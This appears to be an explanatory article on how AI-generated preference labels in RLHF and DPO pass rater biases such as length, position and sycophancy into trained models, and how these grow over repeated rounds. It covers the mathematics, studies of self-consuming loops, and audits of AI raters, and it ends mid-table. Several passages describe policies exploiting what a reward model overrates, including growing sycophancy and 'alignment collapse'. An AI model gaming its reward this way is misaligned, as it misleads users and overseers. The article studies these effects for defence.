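# Bias Amplification and Error Compounding in AI-Generated Preference Labels, and the Filters and Audits Used Against Them

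## How AI-generated preference labels are made and used

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred. Developers use these labels late in training, once a language model can already follow instructions, to push it towards answers that people like better. Human raters supplied the first such labels, which is why the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In many training runs today, an AI rater compares the answers instead. The rater is either a language model that reads both answers and picks one, or a reward model, a network that gives each answer a numerical score. Researchers call this variant reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and they call the model being trained the policy.

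At this stage, the policy learns what counts as a better answer only from AI raters, and those raters make mistakes. The harm from these mistakes depends on their type and on how the developer uses the labels.

### From two answers to a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly typical labelling procedure. One of its examples has two model-written summaries of a Reddit post by someone who adopted kittens, found that they had a parasite, and wants the agency to refund the fee. The first summary is 42 words long, names the parasite and mentions the agency's disclaimer about vet bills. The second is 15 words long and says that the kittens have a parasite and the owner would like the money back.

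The researchers' rater, a model from Google's PaLM 2 family, receives a description of a good summary (coherent, accurate, covering the main points), then the post and both summaries, then the words "Preferred Summary=". In the version that worked best for summaries, the rater first writes out its reasons. The researchers then take the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text and rescale them to add up to one. A result such as 0.6 to 0.4 is called a soft label, and it records how close the choice was. The order of the summaries can sway the rater, so the researchers ask again with the order reversed and average the two results.

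Other developers produce preference labels differently. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), the paper that introduced AI feedback, gives the rater a written principle to judge by. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), an in-house reward model scores sampled answers to writing prompts, while people build and annotate the pairs used to train the model to follow specific instructions.

In every version, the label is relative. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and that sometimes both are wrong.

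### From labels to a trained policy

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 0.2 higher has about a 55% chance, and one that scores 1 higher has about a 73% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

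A developer builds a reward model by taking a language model, replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusting it to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The quantity is small when chosen answers outscore rejected ones and large when the order is reversed. It makes no difference to the formula who did the choosing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describe RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI rater does. The reward model fits the AI rater's preferences, whatever those happen to be.

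Next comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy $\pi$. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the sort of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

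They also showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Turned around, the same equation recovers the score from how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference model did. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

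$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the chosen answer $y_w$ relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. The largest updates come from pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO removes the need for a separate reward model, but the rater still decides which answer is $y_w$.

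### When the rating happens, and which model does it

To build a stored set of labelled pairs, the rater labels a batch once, before training. The developer then runs DPO on the set or fits a reward model to it. The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes this method for writing prompts, with DPO as the training step. Some developers end training with DPO. For example, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese and English model, describes DPO as the last stage, with no reinforcement learning after the model's initial training. People can inspect, filter or relabel a stored set before training the policy on it.

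With live scoring, the rater scores each new answer during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues prompted a language model for a score from 1 to 10, averaged the ten numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave each, and used the result as the reward. They wanted to avoid the staleness of a reward model, which learns from the starting policy's answers and then has to score answers less and less like those as training changes the policy. A prompted language model isn't fitted to those early answers, so it doesn't go stale in this way. But live scoring (by a language model or a fitted reward model) also lets training push the policy toward whatever the scorer overrates. Liu and colleagues note that this can happen even when the scorer is accurate on average over the original comparisons.

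Many pipelines do both. The rater labels stored pairs, a reward model learns from them, and that reward model then scores live.

Developers also choose which model rates the answers. A separate frozen model brings the same blind spots to every batch, but the policy's training cannot alter them. A model can also rate its own answers, using either a frozen copy of the policy or a continually updated one. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) lists these as distinct options, alongside a frozen different model and an ensemble. If the copy is updated, every training step also changes the rater, so a preference picked up early can affect later ratings. Self-rewarding methods work this way, repeating the cycle of answering, rating and training over several rounds.

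### Cost and scale

The main attraction of AI labels is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Human data also takes time to collect. He describes a contract of about $500,000, small by the industry's standards, that delivered data in weekly batches over roughly six weeks, with much of the early data unusable. *Constitutional AI* adds that when developers change what they want from the model, they can rewrite the AI rater's instructions instead of collecting new human labels.

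AI feedback has since become a default method, though leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. This is a practitioner's generalisation, and human raters have many biases too, including a preference for wordy answers. Still, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) starts from the same concern that developers may train the wrong behaviour if they treat cheap AI labels as unbiased substitutes for human ones.

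### An early comparison with human labels

Lee and colleagues tested AI labels directly against human ones, which *Constitutional AI* had not done, using models that are now several generations old. They used a public set of about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts to train two reward models, one on the original human labels and the other on labels from PaLM 2 Large for the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train a separate copy of a much smaller PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators ranked the summaries without knowing which model had written each one.

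The baseline was the same small model after fine-tuning on example summaries but before training on preferences. Evaluators preferred the AI-labelled policy to this baseline 71% of the time and the human-labelled policy 73% of the time. When the two policies were compared directly, evaluators preferred the AI-labelled one 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. They preferred the live-scoring variant's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time. In helpful dialogue, that variant won 66% of the time, even though the rater and the starting policy were the same model checkpoint.

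This was good evidence that AI labels could be useful, but it is easy to overinterpret. Both policies had learned to write longer summaries, averaging 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, against 132 for the baseline. Comparing the two policies head-to-head could not reveal a fault they shared. The evaluators also seem to have preferred longer summaries. After the researchers statistically adjusted for length, the win rates over the baseline fell to 59% with AI labels and 61% with human labels, and the AI-label policy's head-to-head win rate fell to 47%. Both policies also tended to end summaries with stray full stops and spaces, possibly because the reward models scored such endings highly. The researchers used a program to remove these before the evaluators saw the summaries.

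AI judgement also affected the human-label arm, because in both arms the researchers chose which version of each policy to keep by having a language model compare its output with the baseline's. The reward model trained on AI labels matched fresh human verdicts on summaries 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels, yet the resulting policies tied. Agreement with human labels is therefore an imperfect guide to what a reward model will do in training. The main comparison involved a single pass of labelling and training, so it does not show what happens when a developer repeats the process. Lee and colleagues warned that biases could pass from the rater into the labels and that training could then amplify them.

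### Errors that average out and errors that grow

A random error is a wrong label unrelated to any feature of the answers. In the kitten example, the rater preferred the longer summary when sampling randomness was turned off. With the randomness turned up, it preferred the shorter one, after mistakenly crediting it with a detail that appears only in the longer one. On another pair, the same kind of mistake could just as easily have favored the longer summary.

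A systematic bias shifts labels in one direction. Suppose a rater picks the longer answer 55% of the time when people would find the two equally good. Over 100 such pairs, this can't be reliably distinguished from chance. Over 10,000, the share settles within about a percentage point of 55%, and a reward model trained on those labels learns a small but precise preference for length. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues, for human raters under stress, that independent errors centred on the true preference average out as the dataset grows, while a persistent shift in one direction remains. The effect of stress on raters is a hypothesis, but the argument applies to any kind of rater.

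Bias amplification means that a feature becomes more common in the policy's answers than it was in the starting model's, without people wanting more of it. How much more common depends on the penalty. Let the starting model write a long answer half the time and a short one half the time, all equally good. A 55% preference corresponds to a score advantage of 0.2 for the long ones. With $\beta = 1$, the exact solution given earlier has the policy writing long answers 55% of the time. The bias here is merely inherited: the policy leans towards length exactly as much as the labels do. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that the Index SLM developers used for DPO, the same labels lead to long answers 88% of the time. The rater is no more biased than before, but the bias has grown on its way into the policy. (Real training usually stops short of the exact solution, so 88% shows where the pressure points,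 and is no forecast.)

This kind of growth does occur in practice. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found trained models whose opinions were more lopsided than their training data, even on questions the data covered. However, *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that a feature can also spread under an unbiased reward model if the policy's better answers happen to have it, so longer answers alone do not prove that the rater is biased.

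Error compounding occurs when errors from one round of generating answers, labelling them and training on the labels make the labels or the model of a later round worse. Suppose the policy rates its own answers, and the first round of training raises its preference for the longer of two equally good answers from 55% to 60%. The second round then begins with worse labels than the first. A frozen rater would have stayed at 55%, but errors can still compound if the developer makes the newly trained policy the reference model for the next round. That round then starts from a model that already writes long answers 88% of the time, and the penalty holds it there instead of at the original 50%.

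## What the mathematics predicts about random errors, biases and repeated rounds

Short calculations show why random errors and systematic biases behave so differently. Like the earlier example of long answers, these calculations assume the exact solution, so they predict direction and relative speed more reliably than the numbers a developer will see.

### Random flips shrink a preference but keep its direction

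Suppose a rater records the wrong verdict in a fraction $e$ of pairs, whatever the answers look like. If people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, the labels favour A with probability

$$(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

If each label is flipped at random with probability $e=0.2$, a preference of 0.8 for A becomes 0.68. The margin over 0.5 is multiplied by $1-2e$, which reduces it from 0.3 to 0.18, but A is still preferred as long as $e$ stays below one half.

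So a reward model fitted to these labels ranks the pair correctly but understates the gap. In the Bradley-Terry model, 0.8 corresponds to a score gap of 1.39 and 0.68 to a gap of 0.75. Strong preferences lose a larger share of their gap. A 99% preference shows up as 79%, which leaves less than a third of the original gap, while a 55% preference keeps about 60%. More labels reduce the sampling error around 0.68, but the developer has to know $e$ to recover 0.8.

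Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, put the flip rate into the training loss. Write $L(y_w,y_l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair with $y_w$ recorded as the winner. Their corrected loss is

$$\hat L=\frac{(1-e)\,L(y_w,y_l)-e\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

At $e=0.2$ this counts the loss for the recorded label 1.33 times and subtracts a third of the loss for the opposite label. The recorded label is correct with probability $1-e$ and wrong with probability $e$, so when averaged over the flips, the loss for the correct label has weight $\big((1-e)^2-e^2\big)/(1-2e)=1$, and the two contributions from the wrong label cancel. On average, the developer is therefore minimising the loss on clean labels.

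The correction multiplies the error bound by $1/(1-2e)$, so the same guarantee requires roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large, a small, old language model, which they trained to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of them. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 on the classifier's scale and the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. The test was favourable because the researchers introduced the errors themselves, exactly as the formula assumes, and knew the error rate. They suggest tuning the rate on held-out data when it is unknown.

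If the errors depend on what the answers look like, the same correction can do harm. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in half of all pairs and the shorter one in the rest. The rater mislabels 10% of the pairs where people prefer the longer answer and 30% of those where they prefer the shorter one. Its overall error rate is still 20%, as before, but its labels now favour the longer answer 60% of the time. With $e=0.2$, the corrected loss raises the fitted preference to $(0.6-0.2)/0.6$, or 67%. The correction enlarges the bias because it scales up the whole departure from 50%, as if that were a real preference weakened by noise.

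### A systematic bias becomes part of the reward

Let $r$ be the score that matches people's preferences, and let $f$ equal 1 for answers with some feature and 0 for the rest. A rater that favours the feature by a constant amount $b$ chooses as if the score were $r+bf$. If it picks the answer with the feature 60% of the time when people see no difference, $b$ is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A reward model fitted to unlimited labels from this rater learns $r+bf$ exactly, and the best policy becomes

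$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;e^{\,b f(x,y)/\beta}$$

Extra labels only measure $b$ more precisely. The AI labels alone can't distinguish $b$ from a real preference, so removing $b$ requires outside information, such as a sample of human labels.

In practice a feature comes mixed up with other qualities, and then the size of $b$ alone does not settle whether the feature spreads. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact rule. Their subject is sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief, but the rule holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Let $p$ be the feature's share in the reference model's answers to a prompt. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with the feature, $m_0$ the average over answers without it, and $Z$ the average over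 all answers, with $r$ now standing for the learned score, bias included. Training changes the feature's share by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, a feature's frequency changes very little if the model almost never or almost always shows it. The sign of the change depends on $m_1-m_0$. Both $m_1$ and $m_0$ are averages of exponentials, so the highest-scoring answers dominate them.

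Shapira and colleagues also prove that under very weak training pressure, the feature grows if its answers have the higher average score. At ordinary pressure, that test can give the wrong direction. For example, suppose every correcting answer to a prompt scores 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.41, so each beats a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth scores −4.6 and wins 1% of the time. The average agreeing answer scores about −0.09, so the test predicts that agreement will shrink. But with $\beta=1$, $m_1$ is about 1.35 and $m_0$ is 1, so agreement spreads, because training drops the terrible answers and multiplies the mildly overrated ones. An audit that compares average scores would miss this increase.

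Average scores still help predict whether choosing the highest-scoring reply will increase sycophancy. The researchers took questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more replies, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher on average and fell on the rest.

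The rule also gives the smallest correction that stops the growth, which is to subtract $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the score of every answer with the feature whenever that number is positive. When the feature is unrelated to quality, this equals $b$. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that show the feature no more often than the reference model, the resulting policy is the closest to the uncorrected one in KL divergence. They did not train a model this way. The method needs a reliable detector for the feature, and if that detector is another AI model, training can exploit its mistakes too. Preventing any growth is a sensible target for agreement with false beliefs, but the right target for length is less obvious because some questions deserve longer answers than the reference model gives.

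### Repeated rounds multiply the effect

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied loops in which a model's own selected outputs become its next training set. Their motivating case is an image generator that offers four pictures and lets the user pick one. In each round of their model, the generator produces $K$ candidates, a rater picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and the next generator learns to imitate the picks. When $K$ is large, a round changes the probability of an answer $y$ from $p_t(y)$ to

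$$p_{t+1}(y)=p_t(y)\,\frac{e^{\,r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_t}\big[e^{\,r(y')}\big]}$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it only keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Each round therefore multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{r}$, and after $t$ rounds

$$p_t(y)\;\propto\;p_0(y)\,e^{\,t\,r(y)}$$

This is the RLHF solution with $\beta=1/t$, so ten rounds of mild selection have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 0.1. By the same algebra, $t$ rounds of DPO at $\beta$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta/t$ when each round uses the latest policy as its reference model.

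To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people are indifferent to a feature, the rater picks the answer that has it 60% of the time, and 20% of the starting model's answers have it. Each round multiplies the feature's odds (its share divided by the share without it) by $0.6/0.4=1.5$. The table shows how the feature's share changes under several training schemes.

| Training scheme | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | In the long run |
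|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each round continues from the last | 27% | 65% | 94% | 100% |
| The same, but the rater picks from only two candidates | 23% | 39% | 64% | 100% |
| Each round restarts from the original model and answers | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| A tenth of each round's data comes from the original distribution | 27% | 54% | 72% | 77% |
| A quarter does | 25% | 41% | 48% | 50% |
| Half does | 24% | 28% | 29% | 29% |

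The rater is equally biased in every row, but the rows differ in whether one round's gain becomes the next round's starting point. This is why experiments that compare continued with restarted training are so informative. The second row is slower because a pair often contains two answers of the same kind, so the rater has nothing to choose between. Ferbach and colleagues therefore describe a small $K$ as a form of regularisation.

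Restarting does not make up for a weak penalty, though. The 27% figure is for $\beta=1$, and at $\beta=0.1$ a single round raises the feature from 20% to 94%.

Without intervention, the loop eventually keeps only the answers with the highest score. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the rise stops only when all remaining answers score the same. Real quality compounds by the same rule as bias, so if people make the picks and the picks reflect what they want, the loop moves towards what they want. This is why the paper's title refers to optimising human preferences. But repeated rounds don't average out the bias, so an answer that is worse by 0.3 but overrated by 0.41 eventually beats the better one.

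A feature can spread even if it isn't part of the score. The researchers trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a public set of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds of selection, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. The score was a classifier's confidence in the class it assigned to each image. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became more uneven each round. When two thirds of each round's data were real images, the mix stayed roughly even and the average score still rose.

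A biased rater can also improve a model for a while. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated training on synthetic data filtered by a verifier, and finds that the model converges on the verifier's knowledge, which matches the truth if the verifier is unbiased. With a mildly biased verifier, the model improves at first because filtering reduces random variation, then stalls or gets worse as the bias accumulates. With a strongly biased one, it deteriorates. Unlimited samples remove the error due to variance but not the error that comes from the verifier. A developer who stops after a successful first round could easily mistake a mildly biased verifier for an unbiased one.

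Using two raters changes the long-run outcome. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) gives the update for a loop in which one score function makes a fraction $q$ of the picks and a second makes the rest. Under this update, if one rater in the example chooses the feature 60% of the time, another chooses it 40% of the time, and each makes half of the picks from a large pool, the share rises slowly from 20% and settles at 50%. Neither kind of answer disappears, but the original mix is not preserved. Averaging the two raters' verdicts on each pair would have produced a 50% preference and left the share at 20%. In this example, pooling opposite biases within each label therefore preserves the original mix better than dividing the labels between the raters.

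### Original data and human labels hold the loop in place

The last three rows of the table show another way to limit growth, which is to include a fixed portion of original data in every round. The original data pulls the share back towards 20% while selection pushes it up, and the share settles where the two balance. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, derive a formula for this resting point, which gives 29% when half of the data is original. The protection weakens quickly as the original portion shrinks, and when only a tenth of the data is original, the feature still reaches 77%.

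Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far such a loop can drift from its reference distribution if selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of each round's data, where $K$ is the number of candidates per pick. With four candidates, that means less than a quarter. Loops with more selected data may still settle, as the example does, but the theorem does not limit how far they drift.

A related bound concerns labels. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a dataset that gains $m$ human-labelled and $k$ model-labelled examples per round, with a new model trained on everything so far. Let $\delta$ be the most that training can add to whatever bias the dataset already contains. Then the model's bias, measured as its distance from the human labels on some chosen statistic, never exceeds

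$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Let $B$ be the model's bias in the steady state. Human labels have no bias and model labels have bias $B$, so the dataset has a bias of $\frac{k}{m+k}B$. Training adds at most $\delta$, which gives $B\le\frac{k}{m+k}B+\delta$, and solving for $B$ gives the bound. With equal numbers of human and model labels, the bias is at most twice the per-round error $\delta$. With one human label in ten, it is at most ten times that error, and with no human labels there is no bound.

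The strength of the guarantee depends on $\delta$, which must hold whatever labels the dataset contains. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate this with photographs of healthcare workers who could equally be doctors or nurses, two thirds of them labelled as nurses. A model that picks the likeliest label calls all new photos nurses. If there are as many new photos as old ones, the combined dataset is 83% nurses. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probabilities calls two thirds of the new photos nurses, so the share of nurses in the dataset stays the same. In their tests of language generation, toxicity and repetition grew over the rounds, and sampled text was considerably more stable than text from beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation.

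For preference labels, the example is an argument for soft labels. A rater might give the response with the feature a 60% chance of being better in every pair that differs only in that feature. If the developer records those probabilities, the labels keep the 60% preference, but if the developer records only the winner, the response with the feature wins every time, and the labels show an absolute preference before training begins.

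The bound does not apply directly to preference training, because Taori and Hashimoto assume that the input distribution stays fixed and only the labels change. In preference training, the policy also generates the answers that the rater compares, and it is trained to favour high-scoring ones. The per-round error can then be large, and multiplying it by $(m+k)/m$ may give a bound too loose to be useful.

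### When the rater changes along with the policy

The analysis so far assumes a fixed rater, but many developers retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers, partly to keep it up to date. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that this creates a second route for errors, because the policy's answers also change the reward model that will score later answers. The researchers split the full gradient (the direction in which training should adjust the policy) into a term for the current score and a term for the effect on the reward model. Standard algorithms omit the second term. The policy then moves toward answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the mistake. The researchers call this alignment collapse.

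The split is a theorem, under the assumption that the reward model always reaches a unique best fit. The result that collapse follows is narrower. Gauthier and colleagues explicitly describe a suboptimal end state for linear reward models, and in small neural networks they found collapse especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people want. Retraining with accurate labels and a sufficiently flexible reward model may well correct errors instead.

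Wei and colleagues analyse a rater whose preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. They have human users in mind, but the equations would also apply to an AI rater repeatedly updated on the policy's outputs. If all training data come from the rater's picks, any kind of output can take over completely, and one with a large enough early lead will. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a rater that initially preferred aeroplanes drove their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the rater initially preferred cats, cats took over. When real images made up 90% of the data, the classes stayed close to even in both runs.

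The researchers also prove that, with enough reference data, there is only one end state, whatever the starting point. The experiment supports this far better than the theorem does. At the sharpness of choice used in the experiment, the theorem applies only if the rater's picks make up less than one part in ten billion of the training data, but the actual share was a tenth. The constants are worst-case values, as the researchers acknowledge, so the proof shows that a safe proportion exists but doesn't give a usable estimate of it.

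### Does self-rewarding correct a poor start?

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. This is more hopeful than the results above, which suggest that a model that rates its own answers should be at particular risk.

Their measure of a poor start is the condition number

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t\big(y_t^*(x)\mid x\big)}\right]$$

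where $y_t^*(x)$ is the answer that the model in round $t$ considers most probable for prompt $x$. If the top answer always has probability 0.5, $\kappa$ is 2. If it has probability 0.01, $\kappa$ is 100. A high value means that the model spreads its probability thinly. Fu and colleagues first prove that a single round from such a start can fail on a substantial share of prompts, however clever the algorithm, unless the number of samples $n$ is large compared with $\kappa_0$. Then they show that repeated rounds shrink the condition number:

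$$\kappa_T\le U+q^{T}(\kappa_0-U),\qquad q\approx\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

Here $U$ is the level at which it settles, and $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its own top answer on any prompt in any round. This is a contraction, so each round multiplies the remaining distance to $U$ by $q$, which is below one. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=0.01$, and ignoring constants, $q$ is about 1/11, so an excess of 50 drops to 4.5 after one round and to 0.4 after two.

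The improvement here is in the model's confidence. The proof defines the reward as the model's log-probability for an answer, $r_t=\log\pi_t$, and success as putting most of the probability on the model's top answer. Neither definition involves human preference, and the paper describes the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

Putting this reward into the exact solution from RLHF, with the current model as the reference, shows what happens:

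$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round raises the probabilities to a power and rescales them. At $\beta=1$, a model that starts with 60% on one answer and 40% on another moves to 69%, 84% and then 96% on the first, whether or not that answer is right. The top answer never changes in the exact solution, so the starting model determines the outcome. The top answer's probability also grows much faster than with the frozen rater in the table, because the rater's preference sharpens along with the policy.

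Even for confidence, the claim about the start is weaker than it looks. The final bound on the failure rate is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt c}+\frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{(T-1)/2}}$$

The second term vanishes exponentially, but more rounds can't reduce the first. Because $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including round zero, the starting model's worst prompt already limits it. Since $\kappa_0$ is only an average over prompts, $1/c$ can't be smaller than $\kappa_0$, and the first term is always at least $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$. Going from one round to infinitely many can at best halve the bound.

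Self-rewarding can still work in practice. If a model's most probable answer is usually correct, sharpening helps, and Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which log-probability rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. Practical systems also often ask the model to judge its answers explicitly, and those judgements may contain information that its log-probabilities lack. But the theorem does not show that self-rewarding corrects a bias the model already has. If a preference for length makes a long answer the model's top choice at the start, that answer would remain the top choice through every round and become more probable.

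### When more human-curated data backfires

Human data stabilize the loop, and adding more helps when a single model trains on its own outputs and on picks that reflect its users' preferences. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that the effect can reverse when two models train on each other's outputs. Adding human data to the first model changes the data the second trains on. The second model's outputs then return to the first, and may shift it in a different direction than the added human data did.

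The researchers show that extra curation helps only if the curated data push the model in a direction close enough to the one that improves its score to outweigh the distortion from the other model. In their worked example, the curated data push a text model in a direction 45 degrees from the ideal one. This would be an improvement on its own, but after feedback through an image model, the text model's score at equilibrium goes down. The example is weakened by the fact that this equilibrium is unstable. With the numbers given, repeated training moves the two models away from it, so they would not normally end up there.

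An experiment with two image generators gives better evidence. One had a score that favoured warm colours and the other a score that favoured cool ones. Half of the training data was real images and half was curated synthetic images. The researchers added 2,000 curated images to the 8,000 that the warm-colour model received each round. The extra images raised that model's score when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool-colour model. They lowered its score at a higher share, in the setting where the warm-colour model depended most on the cool-colour model and the cool-colour model depended little on it. Some of the extra images came from the cool-colour model, so adding curated data also added images selected for cool colours.

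A developer who trains on several models' outputs therefore can't count human-selected examples as an anchor without checking where the examples came from and what the people were selecting for. When a person picks between two answers from another model, the chosen answer still reflects that model's tendencies, because the person could only choose from what the model had written.

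## How AI raters' choices differ from people's

The calculations above assume that the size of a rater's bias is known. To measure it, researchers show the rater two answers that differ in one feature and check whether that feature affects the rater's choice. Counting how often a rater picks the longer of two ordinary answers isn't enough, because the longer answer often contains more useful information and people may prefer it too.

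### Changing one feature at a time

Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first (or second), is the easiest bias to isolate. Researchers swap the two answers and ask the rater again. The answers haven't changed, so a rater that now prefers the other one must be wrong at least once, whatever people would choose. Researchers can also show the rater two identical answers to see whether it favors one position.

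*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether AI raters prefer longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but contained no new facts. Another 25 pairs set a thorough answer against a copy cut to roughly 40% of its length. A rater that favors length alone will prefer the longer answer in both sets, while one that responds to content will prefer it only in the second.

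Style is harder to change on its own, because a language model has to rewrite the answer and may change other things too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used two rewrites. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so any general side effect of rewriting should appear in both.

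Raters also change some verdicts when they receive the same prompt again. To account for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each original prompt twice. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the edit. This removes most of the random error and leaves the effect of the feature.

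### Position bias has faded and length bias now varies in direction

Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same comparison did. For two older raters, the figures were 37 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 21 (GPT-4o). Position bias persists in typed decision models, a newer and much cheaper kind of rater that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight that the researchers tested had the bias, and in the worst, swapping the answers changed 24 verdicts in 100.

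Position bias is less of a threat to training than one would expect from these numbers, as long as the developer randomises the order of the answers. Each answer then gains from its position as often as it loses, so the bias behaves like random error and doesn't train the policy to favour any particular feature. The bias becomes systematic if, for example, the newest policy's answer always comes first.

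Length is a feature of the answer itself, so randomising the order of the answers doesn't remove length bias. The table shows Soumik's results for five raters released in 2024 and 2025. Each score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the feature minus the share against it, so 0 means no overall preference and 1 means that the rater always chose the answer with the feature.

| Rater | Padded over concise | Markdown formatting over plain prose |
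|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
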